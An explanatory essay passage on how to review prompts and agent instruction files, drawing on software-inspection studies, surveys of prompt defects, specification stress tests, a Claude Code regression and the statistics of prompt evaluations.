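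Even among students the results conflict. Akinola and Osofisan had 20 final-year students inspect a 156-line Java program with 18 planted errors, half of them with a checklist and half without. The researchers report no significant difference. But their table of individual results shows that students without a checklist did better:

| | Without a checklist | With a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of errors found | 46% | 33% |
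| Average time spent | 59 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Errors found per hour, from these averages | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| False alarms in total | 30 | 29 |

A standard test on the 20 individual scores gives a probability of about 0.005 that chance alone would produce so large a gap in the share of errors found. The researchers may have missed this gap because they combined each group of ten into four imaginary teams. The two groups found errors at almost the same speed, so the students with a checklist seem to have found fewer mainly because they stopped sooner. Perhaps they felt finished once they had answered every question. With ten people in each group this is only a guess, but a team that adopts a checklist should make sure reviewers don't stop just because they have answered the last question.

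Gonçalves and colleagues tested whether guidance helps reviewers by reducing cognitive load, the demand a task makes on working memory. They published their design before collecting data. They recruited 70 developers from an outsourcing company in India to review three changes to jEdit, taken from Baum and colleagues' experiment on working memory. Some developers had no aid, some had an 18-item checklist, and some had a "guided" checklist, which took them through the code one class and method at a time and showed only the questions that applied there.

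Most of these developers had little experience of code review, and they found very few defects whatever aid they had. On average they found 12.5% of the defects in the smallest change and 2.4% in the hardest, which is about one defect for every four reviewers. The ordinary checklist was associated with better results on the hardest change, and the guided checklist with better results on the smallest. But with two kinds of checklist, three changes and two measures of performance, chance could easily produce one or two such results.

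The findings on cognitive load were also mixed. Developers with the ordinary checklist reported a lower load on the hardest change, as the researchers had expected, but on the small change those who reported a higher load found more defects, possibly because they were trying harder. The guided checklist added about half an hour to the session. The experiment provides little evidence of how a checklist would affect a competent reviewer, but it suggests that no checklist can make up for not understanding the text.

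### A separate procedure for each reader

Two researchers, Parnas and Weiss, had argued that inspections suffer because every reviewer has the same general responsibility and no systematic way of meeting it. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, tested this argument on requirements documents. They compared three methods:

- In ad hoc reading, reviewers have no prescribed method. Here they received only a classification of defects, which distinguished omissions from information that was wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent.
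- In checklist reading, everyone also received the same list of detailed questions, drawn from checklists used in industry.
- In scenario-based reading, each reviewer followed a procedure for finding one class of defect, and the team divided the classes among its members. One procedure dealt with inconsistent types of data, another with incorrect functions, and a third with missing or ambiguous ones.

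A checklist question such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" leaves reviewers to work out how to answer it. A scenario replaces such questions with a series of steps. The researchers derived the scenarios from the checklist, so a reader with a scenario was responsible for fewer kinds of defect than a reader with the full list.

Forty-eight graduate students, in teams of three, inspected the same two documents that McCarthy and colleagues used to study meetings. Teams using scenarios found more defects than teams using checklists or ad hoc reading, and checklists were no better than ad hoc reading. Readers with a scenario found more of the defects it targeted and no fewer of the others.

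In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent. Scenarios again did best, and checklists again gave no advantage over ad hoc reading. This is useful support, but there were only six teams, which carried out four inspections with each method.

The order of the inspections could have made scenarios look better than they are, because most teams that used scenarios had already practised on another document. Each team inspected both documents, and a team that began with scenarios had to use them again, since its members might have kept using what they had learned. As a result, across the students and professionals, 11 of the 15 scenario inspections were a team's second, while 13 of the 17 ad hoc inspections were a team's first. Porter and Votta found that practice did not explain the differences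 in detection rates.

The failed replication is more worrying. In *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) used the original researchers' kit of materials and found no evidence that scenarios helped. They had difficulty adapting the kit to people with a different background and skills, which may explain the result. But if scenarios work only for certain readers, a team can't assume its own members are among them. The one favourable replication came from two of the original researchers.

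The documents are also only a partial guide to prompts, because most of their text was in formal tables. Tables may suit step-by-step procedures better than free prose does, because a reader can check a table cell by cell.

### Why a goal may do more than a list

The results are reasonably consistent with the idea that reviewers mostly miss defects because they aren't looking for them. Telling people to look for security problems changed what they looked for, and a checklist added little beyond that. Reviewers who knew about MD5 could recognise the problem without help, and those who didn't often couldn't answer the checklist's question about it. Spadini and colleagues' experiment also fits this explanation. Reviewers seldom look for missing checks unprompted, but a comment about one greatly increased the number who found another.

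If this is right, a short instruction that names a neglected kind of defect should help more than a long list of things reviewers check anyway. The instruction may lead reviewers to miss other defects, but a team can limit that risk by giving reviewers different goals, for example by having one look for security problems and another for contradictions.

When reviewers divide the work, each has to find a larger share of the defects they look for, because no one else will catch what they miss. If three reviewers each look for everything, and each independently finds 35% of the defects, together they find 73%. If each instead looks only for a different third of the defects, each has to find 73% of that third for the team to do equally well, which is more than twice the original rate.

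The real requirement is lower, because reviewers who look for everything tend to find the same easy defects and so together find fewer than 73%. Specialised readers also still notice some defects outside their topic, if Porter, Votta and Basili's result holds. But the calculation shows that assigning topics is not enough, because a reviewer told only to "look at the tools" loses the benefit of reading for everything without gaining a better way to search.

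The evidence for giving reviewers a stated goal is stronger than the evidence for dividing the work among them. Braz and colleagues found a very large effect from a stated goal, but their experiment covered two vulnerabilities in one piece of code, and nobody seems to have measured the effect on prompts. The evidence for dividing the work comes from a few dozen inspections of requirements documents, and one attempt to replicate the result failed.

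### Four reading tasks for a prompt

The following tasks apply scenario-based reading to prompts. In each one, the reviewer looks for a single class of defect and produces a written record. Nobody appears to have measured whether these tasks help reviewers find more defects in a prompt.

1. Tool permissions. The reader lists every tool the agent has, using the tool descriptions or the program that supplies them. They then go through the prompt and write down which tool each required action needs. They report any action that has no tool and any tool that one passage requires and another forbids. They also report tools that can spend money or delete data if the prompt doesn't say when the agent may use them. In the shop's prompt, this reader would find out whether the agent can open a ticket for the billing team.

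2. Conflicting rules. The reader copies out every rule with its line number and sorts the rules by subject. For each pair within a subject, they try to think of a situation in which both rules apply but the agent can't follow both. If there is one, they check whether the prompt makes clear which rule takes priority. Sorting saves a great deal of work, since 40 rules form 780 pairs, but eight subjects with five rules each form only 80. The leftover promise of 60-day refunds would end up next to the new 30-day limit. A general rule, such as one about satisfying unhappy customers, has to go under every subject it could affect.

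3. Missing cases. The reader finds every condition in the prompt and writes down what the agent should do when it is true, when it is false, and when the agent can't tell. The refund change covers both recent and older orders. It doesn't cover a customer who has lost the order number, so that the agent can't find out how old the order is.

4. Outside references. The reader lists every file, command, web address, price and policy that the prompt mentions, and checks each against its source. They run the commands where it is safe to do so. This reader would have caught the faulty `pnpm setup` command.

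The written records let a colleague check whether a reader has done the task, which is impossible from an approval alone. Readers should also report any other defects they notice, because these four tasks don't cover everything that can go wrong in a prompt. For example, none of them covers unclear wording, so at least one person should still read the whole prompt without an assigned task.

A team with two reviewers can give each two tasks, preferably done in separate readings so that each reading has a single goal. For a small change, the reviewers need to do only the tasks it could affect. The three-line refund change needs the first three, but it mentions no command, file or web address, so the fourth only involves checking the 30-day limit against the shop's actual refund policy.

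## What defects do prompts and agent specifications contain?

A procedure for finding one class of defect is worth the effort only if prompts often contain such defects. Since 2024, several teams have collected prompts, instruction files, skill files and tool descriptions and looked for faults in them. Reviewers of instruction files complain most often about missing content, and about one in six popular instruction files contains a contradiction. Many of the other published counts cover departures from recommended practice, which may not change what an agent does.

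### A taxonomy without counts

*A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts 27 kinds of defect into six categories. The table gives one of the paper's examples for each category.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Specification and intent | A user writes "Make it better" without giving any criteria. |
| Input and content | A prompt states that a function always returns a positive integer, then asks the model to handle negative values. |
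| Structure and formatting | A prompt opens a block of code and never closes it. |
| Context and memory | A prompt specifies the testing tool pytest, but late in a long session the model writes tests for another tool. |
| Performance and efficiency | A prompt includes 20 complete code files, so some of the text gets cut off. |
| Maintainability and engineering | A developer corrects one copy of a prompt and misses another copy in a different file. |

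The researchers gathered these defects from published papers and from the advice of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, then refined the categories in workshops. They didn't count how often each defect occurs in real prompts, or test whether two people would classify the same defect the same way. Two people would probably disagree sometimes. The paper's example of underspecified constraints, "Generate test cases", also lacks an output format, which is a separate defect in another category.

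A reviewer can't find several of the entries by reading a diff, because they aren't faults in the text. These include malicious messages from users, a lack of testing, and failing to save computing time by reusing text the model has already processed. Tian and colleagues also propose defining defects relative to a particular model and its settings, so the list should change as models improve.

### What went wrong when developers edited prompts

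The first large source on how often these defects occur was *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), which covers 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source Python projects. Its data end in August 2024, before instruction files for coding agents became common, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

Many changes combined several kinds of edit, for a total of 1,463 edits. Additions made up 30.1% and removals 8.8%. Another 25.5% altered the meaning of existing text, and 17.4% reworded it without altering the meaning. These percentages are approximate, because the two people who classified the edits chose labels that overlapped by only 65% in a trial.

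Of 931 commit messages, only 21.9% mentioned the prompt change. Most of those were as vague as "Tweak prompts", and 62 messages (7%) gave any detail. Experienced code reviewers usually start with the author's description of a change, but they would have found nothing useful there for most of these changes. This is a serious problem because the definition of a defect depends on what the author intended.

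The researchers also had a language model compare the old and new versions of each prompt and flag any edit that conflicted with the unchanged text. It flagged 205 changes. Two of the researchers checked them by hand and confirmed 15, a precision of about 7%. Eight of the 15 were contradictory instructions, four were structural faults such as misplaced tags, and three were mismatches between an instruction and its format. One of the contradictions, shortened here, came from a prompt for generating code:

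```
- ... in chunks of 400 lines at a time.
+ ... in chunks of 150 lines at a time.
  ...
  Generate the next 400 lines:
```

In one prompt, the author changed the first number and overlooked the second. A review tool that shows only the edited lines and their neighbours might not display the second number, because its line didn't change. Another prompt asked for chapters of "a meaningful length and not short", and the developers later added "Keep it short!"

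Fifteen contradictions and similar faults in 1,262 changes is a rate of 1.2%. The true rate may be higher, because nobody checked the changes that the model did not flag. Even a low rate adds up when people edit a prompt often. If each change has a 1.2% chance of introducing such a fault and nobody removes any, a prompt has about a 21% chance of containing at least one after 20 changes.

### Instruction files, skill files and tool descriptions

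Newer files grow in the same way. In the pull requests that Shanto and colleagues examined, developers added 4,297 section headings to instruction files and deleted 1,099, a ratio of about four to one. A renamed heading counts as both an addition and a deletion, so the true ratio is probably higher.

Contradictions are fairly common too. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) examined the instruction files of 100 popular projects. A language model flagged contradictions in 28 files, and one of the researchers confirmed them in 16, a precision of 57%. In one file, a guideline required components to be in `packages/ui/components`, but the steps for creating a component put it in `packages/components`.

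Better models may not be the only reason precision was 57% in the newer study and 7% in the older one. The newer study also searched whole files instead of individual changes, and its instructions to the model included examples of real and false contradictions. Neither study measured how many contradictions the model missed.

Contradictions were far more common in files of 200 lines or more. The published percentages imply confirmed cases in 13 of the 42 long files (31%) and 3 of the 58 shorter ones (5%). Doubling the number of rules roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could conflict.

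Two files in the same project seem less likely to contradict each other outright. Shanto and colleagues compared matching sections and found no pair with instructions that an agent couldn't follow together.

dos Santos and colleagues call contradictions one of six "smells", a programmers' term for signs that something may be wrong. The most common smell, confirmed in 58 files, was repeating style rules that a formatting program already enforces. This makes a file longer without necessarily making the agent's work worse.

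Smells are even harder to interpret in skill files. Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, collected advice from 29 web pages and counted each departure from it as a smell. By this standard, 237 of 238 popular skill files had at least one smell, and the average file had 10.5, so having a smell is poor evidence that a file is defective. The most common smell, found in 94% of the files, was that no text discouraged the agent from skipping required steps.

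The counts for individual smells are also rough, because a language model did most of the detection. Researchers who read 53 of the files found that 57% lacked a needed output template, but the model detected this in only 25% of all 238. A more reliable finding is that 20 of the 26 smells are missing content, such as an example or a step for checking the result. The smells also rarely disappeared as developers edited the files.

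Faults in tool descriptions can do more obvious harm. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,831 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for doing so. It found that 3,449 servers (32%) had descriptions that gave the wrong meaning for a parameter, a value the agent has to supply, and 3,093 (29%) had descriptions that didn't explain what a tool returns.

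The researchers then altered tool descriptions and found that this affected which tool a model chose. Among servers that did the same job, the one whose description met the researchers' standard was chosen 72% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. A poor description can therefore leave a working tool unused. A reviewer has to compare the description with the tool's code to notice a wrong parameter.

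### When a specification's principles conflict

Published behaviour specifications are harder to check for contradictions because their principles are broad. For example, "Assume best intentions" conflicts with a rule against giving dangerous information only on certain requests. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* divides Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. It tests whether models comply with the statements, but not whether the statements are consistent with each other. Checking every pair of Anthropic's 205 statements would take 20,910 comparisons, and each would require imagining a situation in which both statements apply.

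Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had models invent the situations:

1. The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had models write requests that set the two values against each other. Other versions of each request leaned towards one value. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the company's board that a move to cloud computing will definitely cut costs by half, with no caveats.
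2. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests.
3. Another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 (extremely opposed) to 6 (extremely in favour). The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, using whichever of the two values gave the larger figure. If five models scored 4, 4, 3, 4 and 3, the standard deviation would be 0.5. If they scored 6, 6, 5, 1 and 1, it would be 2.3. The researchers treated 1.5 or more as high disagreement.
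4. Three models judged whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec, and the majority decided.

The researchers reasoned that if five very different answers all fail, the specification may not allow any acceptable answer. They checked 1,000 scenarios from each of three groups, counting an answer as a failure if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| OpenAI models' answers | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among OpenAI models |
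|---|---|---|---|
| All five comply | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

All five models failed in 9.7% of the scenarios with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least. Zhang and colleagues read some of the flagged cases and found real conflicts. For example, when a request could serve either legitimate research or harm, refusing it went against assuming good intentions, and answering it went against the safety rules.

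In other cases, the specification left the answer open. In one, a user in danger asked how to build a weapon from household items. All the OpenAI models refused, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges accepted all the answers, so the specification apparently gave no reason to prefer the more helpful ones.

The method is good at finding passages that a person should reread, but it can't count a specification's defects. All five models can fail on clear text because their training was imperfect. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the percentages don't show how often conflicts arise in ordinary use. The judges also often disagreed, with agreement of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If one judge's objection is enough, the 9.7% becomes 49.4%.

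Some of that disagreement comes from the specification. In one scenario, a parent asked for a home-schooling science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and a model supplied one. One judge found nothing false in it, but another thought the omission broke the rule on factual accuracy. The Model Spec evidently didn't make clear whether leaving out a fact counts as being inaccurate. OpenAI has since reorganised the document, so some of these problems may be gone.

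A specification can leave a question open without being defective. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, written by a member of OpenAI's alignment team in a personal capacity, describes the Model Spec as a collection of principles and rules, each with a specific authority. The constitution is closer to an account of what makes Claude what it is. If two rules in a rulebook conflict and neither has priority, that is probably a mistake, but a description of character may leave a conflict open so that the model uses its own judgement. An unresolved conflict can still make training less effective by sending mixed signals, as Anthropic notes in its summary of the stress test. A reviewer who finds an open question should therefore ask the author whether it is deliberate.

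### What a reader needs in order to see a defect

Sorting defects by what a reviewer must have at hand to find them is more useful than sorting them into categories such as "structure" or "context", which describe a defect but don't help a reviewer find it. A study of real review comments makes a rough count possible. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) collected 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files and sorted the comments on those files into 16 kinds of concern. Unlike Tian and colleagues, they measured agreement between the people doing the sorting, which was fairly good (an average of 0.72 on a similar scale from 0 to 1).

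The table regroups their 16 concerns. The grouping is a matter of judgement, and some concerns could fit in more than one row. The examples come from several of the studies above.

| What the reader needs | Typical defects | Example | Share of human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | Misspellings, bad formatting, vague wording | "Make it better" | 7% |
| Two distant lines | Contradictions, repetition | 150 lines and 400 lines | 7% |
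| Knowledge of the tools and the project | Wrong facts, broken commands, outdated or invented content, unsafe permissions | A mention of a `public` directory that the project doesn't have | 26% |
| Knowledge of the users and the purpose | Rules that are unnecessary, unwanted or meant for someone else | Advice for the project's maintainer in a file for Claude | 11% |
| A run of the model | Instructions that the model forgets, ignores or overdoes | The forgotten instruction to use pytest | Not counted |
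| Depends on what is missing | Omissions | No list of what a test requires | 25% |

Most of the remaining comments only gave approval. Only 2.8% of the human comments concerned spelling, grammar or layout, and 4.6% concerned vagueness, which is less attention to wording than studies of code review would lead one to expect. People commented much more often on things they could judge only because they knew the project. For example, permission to use every form of `cat`, a command that displays files, looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the command can reach. One reviewer objected to giving Claude this permission because Claude might read a file of secrets and send it to the model.

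These are shares of what reviewers mentioned, so they don't show how many defects of each kind the files contained. Only 792 of the 2,870 pull requests received a comment raising a concern about the instruction file. Contradictions between distant lines are probably underrepresented, since they are hard to notice and dos Santos and colleagues found them in 16 of 100 files. Defects that appear only when the model runs are almost entirely missing, because reviewers can't see them by reading the file.

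The shares may also differ for other kinds of prompt. Developers who review an instruction file will often use the agent themselves, so they know what its users need. A programmer who reviews the shop's refund rules may never have spoken to a customer. Such a reviewer would probably miss more of the defects in the fourth row, which someone from the support team could find more easily.

Reviewers therefore need the complete prompt, the list of tools and access to the project. Reading tasks that cover contradictions, tools, outside references and missing cases would catch many of these defects. None of those tasks would catch an unnecessary rule, so someone should also ask what each new rule is for.

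### Omissions in prompts, code and requirements

Omissions are common in prompts, code and requirements. They were prominent in Fagan's Aetna program and in JPL's inspections, which mostly covered written documents. In instruction files, missing content accounts for a quarter of all human comments and a third of those that raise a concern. The studies counted different things, so they can't show whether prompts have more omissions than code or requirements.

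Omissions differ from ambiguity. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark about descriptions of research ideas, calls a text ambiguous if readers could reasonably interpret a rule or term in several ways, and incomplete if a required part is absent. The shop's prompt would be ambiguous if it promised refunds for "recent" orders, and incomplete if it had no instruction for customers who have lost their order number. A reviewer can point to an ambiguous word in the prompt, but has to think of a missing case unaided.

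A missing case also has different consequences in a prompt than in a program or a requirements document. A program that lacks a case usually does the same wrong thing every time, and a test of that case will reveal it. Engineers can ask about a gap in the requirements, but a model is more likely to fill a gap in its prompt with a plausible guess, which may change from one conversation to the next. One customer without an order number might get a refund while another is refused, and neither conversation would look like an error. This comparison is an inference, since none of these studies measured it.

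But a prompt doesn't need to cover everything. Unlike a program, a model can handle many situations sensibly without instructions for them. Adding a rule for each would lengthen the prompt and create more chances for contradictions. Anthropic's documentation, which dos Santos and colleagues quote, recommends fewer than 200 lines for a CLAUDE.md file because agents follow longer files less reliably. In Yang and colleagues' data, nearly 10% of human comments were objections that a rule was trivial or shouldn't exist.

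A missing instruction is a defect only if, without it, the model is likely to do something the author doesn't want. A shop's model probably needs no rule about greeting customers politely, but it can't guess whether to refund an order that the shop can't find. Reviewers could look for such gaps by checking whether the prompt and common sense together settle how to handle each of 20 recent customer requests. Nobody appears to have measured how many omissions this would find.

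## What can a reviewer not learn by reading a prompt?

A reader can often tell whether an instruction is clear and whether it contradicts another one, but it is much harder to judge how much the instruction will change the model's behaviour. In April 2026, two sentences in Claude Code's system prompt made the agent worse at programming. The people who approved them had not noticed the problem, and several weeks of testing had not revealed it.

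### A length limit in Claude Code

Before releasing Opus 4.7, Anthropic added two sentences to Claude Code's prompt because the new model wrote at greater length than its predecessor. One was an instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words", and the other limited final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the evaluations it ran over the weeks before the release showed no regressions, so it shipped the change with the model on April 16.

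Anthropic had been investigating complaints about Claude Code since early March and eventually traced them to three changes, including this one. During the investigation it ran ablations, removing one part of a prompt at a time and testing again to see what that part does, with a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit in its April 20 release.

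Anthropic doesn't give the original score, the number of runs, or how many other evaluations showed no drop. A company that runs many evaluations will see some scores fall by chance. The drop appeared on two models, which makes chance less likely, and deleting two sentences is such a small change that Anthropic didn't need to be certain. Anthropic also says the limit did harm in combination with other prompt changes, an effect a reviewer could not have seen from those two lines.

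A well-informed reader might still have suspected that a strict length limit could reduce quality somewhat, because Anthropic knew that Opus 4.7's wordiness made it "smarter on hard problems". But nobody could have told from the two sentences whether the loss would be 0.1% or 10%.

Anthropic now runs a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and still ablates individual lines. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. Its guidance for developers now requires that a change meant for one model apply only to that model, because the length limit had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Any change that might make the model less capable also gets a trial period, more evaluations and a gradual release.

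The same report describes a caching bug in program code. On March 26 Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every turn from then on, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of tests. This failure shows that code review can miss bugs, but it isn't evidence about reviewing prompts.

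### Comparing two versions

tianpan.co's *The Semantic Diff* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog, recommends comparing what the model does under the old prompt with what it does under the new one. For the shop's refund change, a before-and-after evaluation could work like this:

1. Collect a fixed set of realistic requests. Some should come from customers with recent orders, older orders or no order number, and others should have nothing to do with refunds, in case the change has side effects.
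2. Decide what counts as success. A program can check whether the agent issued a refund or opened a ticket. Judging its tone takes a person, or another model with written criteria that people have checked.
3. Run the agent with the old prompt on every request, starting from the same clean state each time, and save the transcripts.
4. Do the same with the new prompt, keeping the model, tools and settings unchanged.
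5. Compare the results request by request, and read the transcripts where they differ.

An ablation follows the same steps, except that the new version is the current prompt with one line removed. If the score falls, the line was probably helping. If it rises, the line was probably doing harm, as in Claude Code. If the score stays the same, the line may have no effect, or the suite may not test the behavior the line affects.

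Someone has to read transcripts because the scoring can be wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a benchmark on which Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. The grader rejected answers such as 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…, and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce. After researchers fixed these faults and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, the model scored 95%.

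Many developers skip all this and try each version once. If an agent completes a task 70% of the time under both prompts, one run of each will give different results 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The developer would then wrongly conclude that the edit had helped or hurt.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose an agent completes 70% of its tasks, and a prompt change lowers this to 67%. A team wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (its "power"), and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If every run uses a separate task, the number of runs needed for each version is:

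n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,760

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The middle part measures how much single results vary. The divisor is the square of the difference, so detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many runs.

Large effects are much easier to detect. If a change makes the agent open a ticket in 50% of cases instead of 90%, about 20 runs per version are enough to detect it. This is a good reason to test specific behaviours as well as overall success. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) describe how Google engineers do this, for example by checking that an agent searches the web when someone asks about today's weather. They note that developers can see an overall score move by a few points and have no idea why.

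Running both versions on the same tasks also reduces the number of tasks needed. Both versions will usually pass the easy tasks and fail the nearly impossible ones. Those tasks add no noise to the comparison, because only tasks with different results matter. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired analysis wherever possible. The table shows how much pairing helps if the success rate falls from 70% to 67% and each version runs once on each task.

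| Tasks with different results | Passed only with the old prompt | Passed only with the new prompt | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% (pairing gives no benefit) | 23.1% | 20.1% | 3,760 |
| 20% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 1,740 |
| 10% | 6.5% | 3.5% | 860 |

Even 860 tasks is far more than most teams have. Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. If a team runs 50 paired tasks and a fifth of the pairs give different results, it has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of roughly 16 points. A suite of that size would almost certainly have missed a drop like Claude Code's.

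Running each task several times helps less than adding tasks. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Ten attempts at a hard question will mostly fail together, so an analyst who treats all 1,980 answers as independent will be too confident. Published margins of error are often too narrow already. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small.

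### Why testing every line raises false alarms

A team that tests 40 lines by removing each one in turn should expect two false alarms at the 5% significance level, even if none of the lines has any effect. The chance of at least one is 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). If the team scores each removal on ten separate evaluations, it should expect about 20 false alarms. These could easily lead developers to delete or rewrite harmless lines, or to keep useless ones because the score happened to drop without them.

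The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 40 lines, each result would need a probability below 0.125%, which roughly doubles the number of runs per line. Testing every line once at the 5% level, then retesting only the suspicious ones with new runs, usually takes fewer runs. If the first round produced two false alarms, on average 0.1 would remain after the second.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of several models. A third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

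Testing a prompt by removing one line at a time can also miss effects. If the prompt states a rule twice, removing either copy may change nothing, although removing both would change the model's behavior. A developer who tested each copy separately might conclude that neither was needed and delete both.

Noise also affects the decision to approve a change. tianpan.co suggests blocking any change whose outputs win fewer comparisons than the current version's. If the two versions are equally good, this rule will block the change about half the time. Mullen and Gunderman give better advice, which is to track pass rates over larger batches and not block a change on a single noisy run.

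### Instructions that agents follow without doing better

An agent can follow an accurate prompt and still complete no more tasks than it would without one. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested repository instruction files with four combinations of agent and model. It used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark of problems in popular Python projects, and 138 new tasks from 12 less popular projects whose developers had their own instruction files. The agents attempted each task with no instruction file, with one written by a model and, for the new tasks, with the developers' file. An attempt succeeded if the resulting code passed the tests.

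| Compared with no file | Change in tasks completed | Probability of so large a gap by chance | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written file, SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Model-written file, new tasks | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Developers' file, new tasks | +2.4% | 0.21 | up to +19% |

None of the changes in completion rates is statistically significant. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* says the experiment showed lower completion rates, but the current version of the paper shows only that costs rose. The developers' files did better than the model-written ones (p = 0.038), a difference that is significant on its own but not after correcting for the four comparisons.

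The cost was higher because the agents followed the files and so did the extra testing and exploring. For example, they used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Many files included a project overview, which a reviewer would probably consider helpful, but the overviews didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

Instruction files could still be useful despite these results. The experiment measured whether code passed tests, so it would not have detected other benefits, such as agents following a team's naming conventions. The results are also consistent with a modest benefit from the developers' files, since the margin of error around the 2.4% is nearly four points.

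Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no measurable effect on success, but with at most 17 tasks per agent, the study could easily have missed one. In Khatri's simulation, it had only a 57% chance of detecting a difference of 30 points. Khatri did find a possible benefit that success rates would not show. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With that file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. This result needs confirmation because it comes from five tasks and Khatri noticed the pattern only afterwards.

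### The same words on a different model

An instruction that helps one model can limit a later one. In July 2026, Thariq Shihipar wrote in Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that the company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Older models had written so many incorrect code comments that Anthropic accepted a strict rule against comments, even though the rule was sometimes wrong. Shihipar explains that newer models can judge when a comment is useful.

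Anthropic published no scores, so outsiders can't tell how small a loss its evaluations would have detected. Its first evaluations of the length limit, in April, had also shown no loss. Coding evaluations might also miss the effect of rules about rare events, such as an agent deleting a user's files. But the cut is good evidence that much of the old prompt no longer helped with ordinary programming.

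Anthropic has softened several other instructions for newer models. The last row of this table comes from the two prompts Breunig compared.

| For older models | For newer models |
|---|---|
| "default to writing no comments" | Match the commenting style of the surrounding code |
| "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." | "Use this tool when..." |
| No bullet points in reports and explanations unless the user asks | Lists when the user asks, or when they make complicated content clearer |

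A reviewer cannot tell which column is correct without knowing the model. The emphatic wording in the second row was a reasonable remedy for models that used their tools too little. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt and might use a tool too often if that wording stayed. The guide links to separate advice for different models and tells developers to retest any technique described for one model before using it with another. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and "can degrade output quality". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* similarly advises against carrying over every instruction from an older prompt.

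This kind of fault is hard to notice because nothing visibly breaks. The blog post *Prompts are technical debt too* points out that a developer whose old prompt hampers a new model may conclude that the model is disappointing. The prompt's text hasn't changed, so there is no diff to review. A team therefore needs to rerun its evaluations whenever it changes models.

The evaluations may need to change as well. Of the 15 tasks that both of Khatri's agents attempted, six gave mixed results for one agent while the other always passed or always failed. A task that a model always passes or always fails is of little use for detecting the effect of a small change to its prompt, so a suite chosen to be sensitive for one model can be much less sensitive for another.

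### Is reading the wrong way to review a prompt?

Some practitioners conclude that reviewers should look at behaviour and disregard the text. *A Prompt Diff Hides Its Own Blast Radius* (tianpan.co, 2026) calls the line diff "the wrong unit of measurement" because changing three words can affect an instruction several paragraphs away. In *The Problem is Prompt Debt*, Breunig (2026) wants developers to specify behaviour "with measurements, not prose" and let software search for a prompt that scores well. Amanda Askell of Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2024), described a less extreme version. Developers write test messages on which the model misbehaves, find a system prompt that corrects the behaviour, look for messages where the model misapplies the new prompt, and repeat.

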